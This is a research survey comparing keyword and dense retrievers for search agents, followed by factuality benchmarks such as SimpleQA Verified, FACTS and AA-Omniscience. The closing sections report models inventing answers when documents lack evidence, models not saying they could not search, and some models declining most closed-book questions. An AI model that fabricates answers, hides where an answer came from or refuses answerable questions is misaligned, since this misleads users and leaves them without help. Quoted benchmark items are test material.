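When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents in an oracle test, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. As a rough check, if GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions when it had the evidence and none when it didn't, it would score 0.164 × 93.5 = 15.3% with BM25 and 0.369 × 93.5 = 34.5% with the dense retriever. The real scores are 14.6% and 35.4%. The match is partly luck, because recall here counts documents rather than questions, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 failed mainly because its searches missed the evidence.

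The oracle test also gave GPT-4.1 the full text of each document. When Chen and colleagues let the agent open whole documents, its score with the dense retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. So some of the gap between 35.4% and 93.5% comes from documents that the agent found but could not read to the end.

Weaker models had more trouble searching than reading. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of the questions when given the evidence documents, and most of its gap with GPT-4.1 came from 50 questions whose documents didn't fit in its context window. When Qwen3-32B had to use the dense retriever, it searched less than once per question and scored 10.4%.

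BM25 gains much more than a dense retriever does when a model writes good queries. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as the query, BM25's top 100 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents, compared with 47.7% for the dense retriever. GPT-5's 23 BM25 searches per question returned at most 116 documents, which contained 61.7% of the evidence. The dense retriever's advantage shrank from a factor of ten to 1.3. The questions average 132 tokens and consist largely of ordinary words, which BM25 counts along with the few that matter, but an agent can search for only the rare ones.

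Chen and colleagues' main results don't include a closed-book score, so they don't measure how much search adds to memory. The closest substitute is Qwen3-32B with BM25, which found only 3.1% of the evidence documents and answered 3.5% of questions correctly, so it was answering almost entirely from memory or by guessing. GPT-5 might remember considerably more.

### Reasoning effort

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have three settings for how much they reason before acting. Chen and colleagues tested all three.

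| Model and effort | Searches per question, dense | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 1.9 | 4.1 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 13.6 | 16.4 | 29.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 23.9 | 21.1 | 34.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 2.2 | 9.5 | 24.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 9.6 | 23.7 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 18.4 | 28.7 | 42.9 |

With the dense retriever, going from low to high effort added 21 points for the smaller model and 18 for the larger one. Switching from BM25 to the dense retriever at the same effort added less, between 9 and 15 points. The smaller model at high effort also beat the larger one at low effort. Most of the gain from higher effort probably comes from searching more, because the share of evidence the smaller model found rose from 17% to 49%. But going from medium to high effort nearly doubled the number of searches and added only about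 five points.

### A reply from keyword search: Pi-Serini

Chen and colleagues ran BM25 with default settings, and they let the agent see only five results per search. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, suspected that this had made keyword search look worse than it is. They built an agent called Pi-Serini, which uses BM25 with different settings and three tools:

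- One tool runs a keyword query, stores the top 1,000 results and shows excerpts from the first five.
- Another lets the agent page through the stored results without a new search.
- The third opens a document and reads it in blocks of up to 200 lines by default.

Each question has a 300-second limit. After 210 seconds, the program blocks the tools and prompts the agent to answer with what it has.

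Pi-Serini scored 74.6% with GPT-5 and 83.1% with the later GPT-5.5. Hsu and colleagues used a different model as judge from Chen and colleagues, so they marked the older GPT-5 runs again with their own judge. This raised the BM25 score from 55.9% to 58.3% and the dense retriever's from 70.1% to 73.0%. Under the same judge, Pi-Serini with GPT-5 beat the old BM25 agent by 16 points and the dense one by 1.6 points. The smaller lead is 13 questions out of 830, which could easily be chance. Pi-Serini also reduced the cost of a full run with GPT-5 from $400 to $95.

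To see how much the BM25 settings mattered, Hsu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 100 of the questions with the same tools and time limit. The agent got 64% right with the search software's defaults, k<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and b = 0.4, and 82% right with k<sub>1</sub> = 25 and b = 1. The 18-point difference is too large to be noise, but with only 100 questions, the true gain could well be 10 points or 25.

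### Why the defaults fail on long documents

The default settings suit short passages, where a word seldom occurs more than once or twice. In a document of average length, BM25 gives a word that occurs f times the share f/(f + k<sub>1</sub>) of its IDF. The score for ten mentions, relative to one, is therefore

$$\frac{10/(10+k_1)}{1/(1+k_1)}=\frac{10\,(1+k_1)}{10+k_1}$$

With the default k<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, a page about the town of Crawley that names it ten times scores 1.74 times as much for that word as a page that mentions Crawley once. At k<sub>1</sub> = 25, the first page scores 7.43 times as much.

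The constant b also matters, because the documents vary greatly in length. The median is about 2,000 tokens and the mean is nearly 8,000, and one in ten documents is longer than about 14,000. The next table extends the calculation to a document ten times the average length. The values in each column are scaled so that one mention in a document of average length equals 1.

| Document | Default (0.9, 0.4) | Tuned (25, 1) |
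|---|---|---|
| Average length, one mention | 1 | 1 |
| Average length, ten mentions | 1.74 | 7.43 |
| Ten times as long, one mention | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Ten times as long, ten mentions | 1.34 | 1 |

With the default settings, a 50,000-word local history that names Crawley ten times gets 77% of the score that a page about Crawley gets for the same ten mentions. The history is also long enough to contain most of the other query words, probably, so it can easily rank first. With the tuned settings, it gets 13%. At b = 1, ten mentions in a document ten times the average length count as much as one mention in a document of average length, so BM25 ranks documents roughly by how densely they use the query words.

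*Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found that similar values worked best, with b = 1 and k<sub>1</sub> around 10. In Hsu and colleagues' own grid search, a k<sub>1</sub> of 16 worked best. Accuracy with 16 was 81.1%, almost the same as with 25, so the result doesn't depend on a single value of k<sub>1</sub>.

### What Pi-Serini can't show

Hsu and colleagues changed the retriever settings, the number of results, the tools and the stopping rule all at once, and they never tested a dense retriever in their own system. Their result shows that BM25 can support a very good agent, but not that it is as good as dense retrieval for the same agent.

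Their own measurements suggest that the tools account for part of the improvement. In the old runs, GPT-5 saw excerpts from 61.7% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 79.0% with the dense retriever. In Pi-Serini it saw 62.7%, using 11 searches instead of the old BM25 agent's 23, and answered 16 points more questions correctly than that agent. It could also open documents, which the old agents could not, and it opened about four per question. GPT-4.1 gained eight points from a similar reading tool with the dense retriever. If GPT-5 gained as much, the dense agent would be ahead again.

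BM25 still depended heavily on its settings. In the 100-question test, GPT-5.4 saw only 50.7% of the evidence documents with default BM25 and 70.4% with the tuned version. Storing more results per search helped much less. Going from five to 1,000 raised the share of evidence somewhere in the list from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the agent looked at never exceeded 74.7%. Hsu and colleagues don't report how depth affected accuracy. Their 94.7% figure for GPT-5.5 counts every document in the stored lists, including hundreds per search that the agent never saw.

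Hsu and colleagues also cite a dense agent built on GPT-5.2 as a sign that a dense retriever doesn't guarantee good answers. The agent scored 45.1% in Meng and colleagues' study, while Pi-Serini scored 70.5% with the same model. But the dense agent had a limit of 100 rounds, and it reached that limit on 354 of the 830 questions, which counted as wrong. It answered about 79% of the other 476 correctly. Those were probably the easier questions, but the 45.1% is still mostly a result of the limit.

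### Changing only the retriever

Meng and colleagues ran the missing test with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They kept the prompt and search tool the same and changed only the retriever. They also cut the collection into 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words and repeated the test. The agent saw the first 512 tokens of each result when it searched documents, and the matching passage when it searched passages. ColBERTv2 is a dense retriever that stores one vector for every token in a text.

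| Retriever | Text it indexes | Evidence found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | Whole documents | 36.6 | 25.9 |
| BM25, k<sub>1</sub> = 10, b = 1 | Whole documents | 64.7 | 50.6 |
| BM25, default settings | First 512 tokens | 64.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | First 4,096 tokens | 57.0 | 42.1 |
| ColBERTv2 | First 512 tokens | 63.3 | 48.1 |
| BM25, default settings | Passages | 61.6 | 57.2 |
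| Qwen3 Embedding | Passages | 47.0 | 41.7 |
| ColBERTv2 | Passages | 55.2 | 52.1 |

The first and fourth rows reproduce Chen and colleagues' finding that the dense retriever is far better than BM25 with default settings. Tuned BM25 instead leads by 8.5 points, but Meng and colleagues warn that they chose its settings using all 830 test questions, without similarly tuning the dense retriever. The passage results avoid this problem because BM25 used its default settings and still beat Qwen3 Embedding by more than 15 points. With a second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, BM25 led Qwen3 Embedding by nine points, though ColBERTv2 was slightly better than both.

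In the third row, deleting everything after the first 512 tokens of each document from the BM25 index nearly doubled the agent's accuracy. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the documents being closer in length. Another reason is probably that BM25 can rank a full document highly for a sentence in the middle, but the agent sees only the opening and can't tell why the document matched. If the index contains only the opening, the agent always sees the text that matched. Qwen3 Embedding processed at most the first 4,096 tokens of each document in both studies, so it already had some of this advantage.

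The wording of queries also helps BM25. Agents write short strings of keywords, often with quotation marks, such as "61,880" and *football attendance*, while dense retrievers are mostly trained on full questions. Meng and colleagues had a model turn each query into a question, such as "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?", using the agent's recent reasoning to infer what information was needed. Accuracy on passages rose from 41.7% to 45.9% with Qwen3 Embedding and fell from 57.2% to 55.7% with BM25. So the wording explains some, but not most, of BM25's lead on passages.

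### Scientific papers

BM25 also outperformed dense retrieval in *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test with 1,200 questions about a collection of some 200,000 scientific papers. Half of the questions have a single paper as their answer. On these, an open research agent called DR Tulu, given five results per search, found the right paper 75.8% of the time with BM25, 46.9% with the dense retriever gte-Qwen2 and 38.7% with ReasonIR, a dense retriever trained for questions that need reasoning. On broader questions, which asked for a set of related papers, BM25 and gte-Qwen2 were about equal.

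Long documents didn't hurt BM25 here, although the papers average 13,376 tokens, about twice the length that Hu and colleagues measured for BrowseComp-Plus. Papers in a field probably vary less in length than web pages, so a few very long documents can't dominate the rankings. The dense retrievers had to fit up to 32,000 tokens into one vector.

The questions favoured keyword search. A typical question names one paper and quotes the titles of two works that both it and the target paper cite, so those titles appear word for word in the target paper's reference list. When Hu and colleagues removed the shared citations from the questions, accuracy with BM25 fell by 24.6% in relative terms, more than when they removed any other part. Truncating the search results did little harm, because the agent still saw each paper's title and abstract and only had to name the paper.

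Document length and what the agent gets to read explain the results better than query style does. Hu and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those on BrowseComp-Plus partly because agents there write queries in natural language, while DR Tulu writes keywords. But the queries Meng and colleagues recorded are mostly keywords and quoted phrases. In one of Hu and colleagues' own tests, a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model wrote its queries in natural language, and BM25 still found twice as many of the right papers as gte-Qwen2 (35.0% and 17.5%).

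### Code

In code search, dividing the text had the opposite effect. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, collected 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects and tested how well retrievers found the files each change had edited. On the main set of queries, which are cleaned-up problem reports, a dense retriever led BM25 by 0.121 in nDCG@10, the ranking score used in BEIR, when both searched 1,000-character chunks. The lead fell to 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files.

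Small chunks suit the dense retriever, which cuts off long inputs, but they can separate words that belong together, such as a function's name at the top of a file and an error message further down. Small chunks help on web pages mainly because a page can be very long and cover many subjects, and because the agent then reads the part that matched. Xue and colleagues scored only the ranking of files in this test, so showing a reader the right part of a file did not raise the score.

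The dense retriever's remaining lead came largely from queries that lacked the rare names in the code. Xue and colleagues had a language model guess likely function names, file names and error terms from the description, then added these to the query. On the problem reports, this raised BM25's score from 0.498 to 0.613, above the 0.532 that the dense retriever scored on the original query. Adding the same words to the dense retriever's query raised its score by only 0.03 to 0.07 across the four sets of queries. A search agent does much the same when it chooses its own search terms, which may be why grep, a program that lists every line containing a given string, is enough for coding agents.

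Xue and colleagues don't recommend dropping the dense retriever. Combining the two rankings with reciprocal rank fusion scored 0.609 on their development questions, compared with 0.550 for the dense retriever and 0.507 for BM25. On 539 new questions, the fused ranking beat the dense retriever by only 0.019. They also built about 30 programs to predict which retriever would do better on a given query, but the best one did not beat always fusing the rankings by a margin they could distinguish from chance.

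### A better model or a better retriever

In Chen and colleagues' agent, changing the model made a larger difference than changing the retriever. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with the dense retriever, while replacing BM25 with the dense retriever added 21 points for GPT-4.1 and 14 for GPT-5. Xue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in code. Over 96 tasks, the share of the time an agent found the right files differed by only about 4 points between a plain shell, a keyword index and a dense index. On a smaller set of 30 tasks, changing the model and its set-up moved the share from 3% to 30%.

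Some failures come from how the model searches rather than from the retriever. In Pi-Serini, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% with the same index and tools. On the question about the artist, GPT-5.5 first guessed the wrong town. When its searches led nowhere, it returned to the clues, searched for a town by its population and the date 1316, and found Crawley. Opus noticed a musician in its first results and spent most of its remaining searches on him, adding one unconfirmed detail after another. Hsu and colleagues call this premature branch commitment, and also found it in other cases where GPT-5.5 did better.

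These comparisons understate what retrieval can do because they cover only a few ways of searching. Meng and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter reranker, monoT5, reorder BM25's top 50 passages before the agent saw the best five. With this setup, gpt-oss-20b scored 68.9%. The same model had scored 25.9% with default BM25 on whole documents, so changes to retrieval alone raised its score by 43 points. This is close to the 70.1% that GPT-5 scored with the dense retriever in Chen and colleagues' test. Both tests used the same judge, but the comparison isn't exact because newer software for running the model had already raised gpt-oss-20b's score with Qwen3 Embedding from 34.6% to 42.1%.

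### Searching without a retriever

An agent can also search without any ranking. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the BrowseComp-Plus documents as plain files, with grep and other command-line tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% this way and 69.0% with Qwen3 Embedding. The two agents ran in different software, which may also have affected the scores. A test of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions has the same weakness, but it suggests how much the tools might contribute. The model scored 32% with BM25, 45% with the dense retriever, 61% with only grep and a file reader, and 73% with a full set of shell commands.

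The shell agent found only 28% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 57% for the dense retriever, but it made up for this by searching inside the documents it found and reading the lines around each match. The reading tool gave GPT-4.1 the same advantage, as passages did for gpt-oss-20b.

The method doesn't scale well, because grep returns every match in no useful order. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, Sonnet's accuracy on 100 questions fell by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from 39 to 87 per question. At 400,000 documents, it scored 37.5%. Ranked indexes handle larger collections much better. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection almost a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. These scores were too low to begin with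 to fall much, and nobody has repeated the test with a strong agent. But BM25 ranked the evidence higher in the larger collection, probably because the extra text gave it better estimates of which words are rare.

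## The strongest models with and without search: SimpleQA Verified and FACTS

The agents on BrowseComp-Plus always had a search tool, so their scores don't show how much the strongest models can answer from memory. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, which Google researchers published in 2025, measure this directly, and FACTS also has a separate search test. Independent testers have since added scores for newer models. The best closed-book scores are now far higher than those of GPT-4's generation, but it is harder to say how much search still adds, because testers seldom give one model the same questions with and without search.

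### Cleaning up SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, when leading models had nearly mastered TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Its 4,326 questions ask for obscure facts with short answers, and each one comes with at least two web pages that should support the answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong answers in the key and a lot of repetition. For instance, 119 questions ask when some municipality in Colombia was founded. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions:

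1. They kept one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664.
2. They removed questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers, which left 1,855.
3. They balanced the topics and types of answer, because a third of the original questions asked for a date. This left 1,218.
4. They compared the listed answers with the source pages and with the answers of models that could search. Where these conflicted, they corrected the question or dropped it, which left 1,073.
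5. They dropped 73 questions that the leading models had all answered correctly.

One remaining question asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. The answer is 25. For larger numbers, the answer key now gives a range. For example, it lists 8,282 UN Volunteers in 2019, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about two points.

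When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. That may be why GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored about four points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, although the average over 13 models hardly changed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in the paper, answering 55.3% of the questions correctly without tools. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 72.1%, according to a table in Rivus' *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*. The table lists that score beside results from the original SimpleQA, but the two question sets are about equally hard, so the rise is roughly 17 points whichever set was used.

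Haas and colleagues report that performance is nearly perfect with tools such as search, though they give no exact figure. They recommend using the test only to measure memory. If Gemini 3 Pro is also nearly perfect with search, then search raises its score on these questions by up to 28 points.

SimpleQA Verified is a favourable case for search because every question began with web pages that contain its answer. The fourth step also compared the answer key with the answers of models that could search, so questions those models got wrong were more likely to be corrected or dropped. Some of the near-perfect performance therefore comes from how Haas and colleagues cleaned the set.

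### Scoring "I don't know"

A grader model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by naming every plausible answer. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If c is the share correct and a is the share attempted, it simplifies to

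$$F_1=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{a}{c}}=\frac{2c}{1+a}$$

The table shows five of the 13 models, in percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 |

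Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1, but Flash answered 69% of the questions incorrectly and Opus only 16%.

F1 does little to discourage guessing. If a model attempts one more question with probability p of being right, its expected F1 rises whenever p is greater than half its current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right raises expected F1. If the score is the share correct, guessing always helps. If it is the share correct minus the share wrong, usually called a net score, a guess helps on average only when it is more likely right than wrong.

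Abstention also makes it hard to compare how much models know. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that when the research group gave models only the bare question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The two Claude scores therefore mostly measured caution. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction that calls the test a guessing game and asks for a single best guess. The average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired its older scores. The new scores measure memory better but no longer show how a model behaves when it is unsure.

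Because the questions are public, a model can also learn the answers in training. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

### FACTS: one part for memory, one for search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) presents four tests of factual accuracy. FACTS Parametric tests closed-book answering, and FACTS Search gives the models a search engine. The other two cover questions about images and answers based on a supplied document.

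FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users had shown interest in and picked the least common topics among them. Some read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question with the help of search, and they kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the results supported the answer. They then gave the questions to five open models without search and discarded every question that any of the models got right. Three people checked each remaining answer.

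The 1,884 questions in FACTS Search come from four sources:

- Human writers contributed 328 questions that no single search should settle, and checked that Gemini 1.5 failed on them even with search.
- Another 932 are two-step questions about obscure subjects. A program replaced the name in a simple question with a description, as in "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon's birthplace.
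- Gemini wrote 268 questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, and the researchers dropped those that Gemini could answer with ordinary web search. One asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years.
- The last 356 chain together facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of entities. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*).

The researchers also removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. Every model used the same search engine, Brave.

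The table gives percentages for six of the 15 models. "Wrong" is whatever remains after the correct and declined answers.

| Model | Parametric: correct | Parametric: wrong | Parametric: declined | Search: correct | Search: wrong | Search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 33.5 | 7.9 | 75.3 | 19.3 | 5.4 |
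| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 55.4 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 22.5 |

The fourth column is higher than the first by 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 22 for GPT-5 and less than one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences don't measure what search adds, because the two parts use different questions. The Parametric questions are hard to answer from memory but easy to look up, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already found a supporting Wikipedia page for each. The Search questions are hard even with a search engine, and many need several steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably gain a great deal from search on the Parametric questions, for which it wrote the first draft of the answer key.

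Comparing models within one part is safer than comparing scores across parts. Across all 15 models, Parametric scores run from 15.8% to 76.4%, and Search scores from 60.0% to 83.8%. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the Parametric questions, 47 points fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with a search engine it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by four points on the Search questions. So a model that answers few questions from memory can still do well with search. The filters may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's results by a few points, since two of them removed questions that closely related models could answer.

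Cheng and colleagues give one result for the same questions with and without search. Before the final filter, Gemini models of the time scored 30% on the two-step questions without search and 38% with it. This gain is small, but those models were older and may have been poor at searching in steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a second, less reliable case. It scored 60.0% on the Search questions with a search engine, and the set includes only questions it had missed without one. A model that fails once may succeed on a second try, so its real closed-book score on these questions is somewhat above zero.

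The best recent comparison of a model with and without search on the same questions is still Walters and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Luna, but all the questions were about facts that had changed since its training.

### The newest closed-book scores

The most informative test of memory for models released this autumn is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The questions cover business, health, law, science, software engineering and the humanities. Net scores range from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, while a refusal loses none. Some of the questions are private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorised test questions don't seem to be inflating the results.

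In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net score of 67, and 79% of its answers were correct. Fable 5.2 also took the next two places at lower reasoning settings, and no OpenAI or Google model scored above 64.

In the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

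Fable 5.2's two figures also show what happens when it doesn't know. If 79% of its answers were right and the net score was 67, about 12% were wrong, and it declined or partly answered the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the answers that weren't correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}\approx\frac{12}{12+9}\approx57\%$$

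So when Fable 5.2 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, did so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of all. But they can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, or their net scores would have been above 64. A low rate also doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since the third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards.

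This matters for retrieval because a refusal can trigger a search, while a confident wrong answer can't. Suppose a system searched only when the model didn't commit to an answer, and every search succeeded. Fable 5.2 would reach about 88%, because the 12% of questions it answered wrongly would go unchecked. Gemini 4 would reach at least 96%, despite remembering less. Real searches sometimes fail, and a system that always searches wouldn't depend on refusals, but the calculation shows that the model with the best memory isn't necessarily the best at deciding when to search.

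Newer models sometimes abstain less often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, which implies that slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on Anthropic's own set of hard questions, 60.1% of responses from Mythos Preview, an earlier model, were correct and 12.9% were unsure, leaving 27% wrong.

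### LLMPEDIA: checking what models write unprompted

All these tests cover only what somebody thought to ask. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models write whole encyclopedias from memory and then checked samples of the text. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, which linked to other subjects. A program removed duplicates and unsuitable links, the model wrote an article for each remaining link, and the process repeated. GPT-5 mini produced about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B about 120,000 each.

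They checked the articles on 2,010 subjects by splitting them into 20,092 claims. A small language model compared each claim with text from Wikipedia or selected websites and labelled it supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the evidence. The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so that a false claim couldn't influence which evidence was found.

In a random sample of GPT-5 mini's claims, 68.4% were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were impossible to judge. The same model got 57% of its attempted answers wrong on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the difference is probably because a model writing freely can stick to facts it remembers well, while on a test it has to give one particular detail, often for a question that was kept because other models had missed it.

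The 1.2% error rate is also a minimum. To refute an invented date, the checker needs a source that gives the real one, and there may be none for an obscure subject. The true error rate could be from about 1% to 32%, depending on how many of the unjudged claims are false.

The evidence gets thinner further from the starting subject, Vannevar Bush. One link away from him, 94.0% of claims were supported and 4.0% were impossible to judge. Six links away, the figures were 56.0% and 43.0%, and Wikipedia covered only about half of the subjects. The share of refuted claims never rose above 2%. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that GPT-5 mini doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that outside evidence doesn't cover what it knows. The data fit equally well with the model stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and they acknowledge in their abstract that the evidence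 can't separate rare knowledge from plausible invention. They also warn that some of the subjects may not exist.

At least some of the unjudged claims are true. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and couldn't settle the other six. When the checker used other websites, it found support for five of those six.

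The unjudged claims are a problem for retrieval as well as for memory. A system that searches Wikipedia and the selected websites can't confirm a detail that they don't contain. A query about the claim itself might find more than a search for the subject's name did, so the 30.5% may overstate how many claims retrieval can't check.

### Errors that remain with search

With search on, the most obvious remaining errors are on questions that take several steps. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on FACTS Search but still got 11.8% of the questions wrong. Grok 4 Fast searched more than any other model, averaging 4.7 searches per question to Gemini 3 Pro's 3.4, but scored lower, at 67.3%.

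Models with search also make errors in ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI measured errors in real ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on and reported the results in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 with thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Each response made about seven correct claims, so there was roughly one wrong claim for every three responses. OpenAI's older o3 model got 12.7% of its claims wrong and made major errors in 22.0% of its responses.

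OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that GPT-5 with thinking did better on public tests that ask for long factual answers, with 1% of claims wrong or fewer. Real users presumably ask messier questions, including some on which the web has little or contradictory information. So a near-perfect score on short questions with clear answers probably overstates how reliable a chatbot with search is in practice.

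Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing errors. But those users were talking to earlier models, so the test is made up of earlier models' mistakes, and almost any new model would look better on it.

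Another error is to answer even when the search finds nothing useful. Signal65, an industry testing lab, asked models questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. GPT-5.6 Sol invented an answer to 10.3% of them, Claude Opus 5 to 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.7%. In Joren and colleagues' 2024 test, the models gave wrong answers to 15–40% of questions with insufficient passages. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the best models now seem to be much better at recognising when evidence is missing.

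A model may also fail to mention that it couldn't search, so the reader can't tell that the answer came from memory. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a search, with the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.
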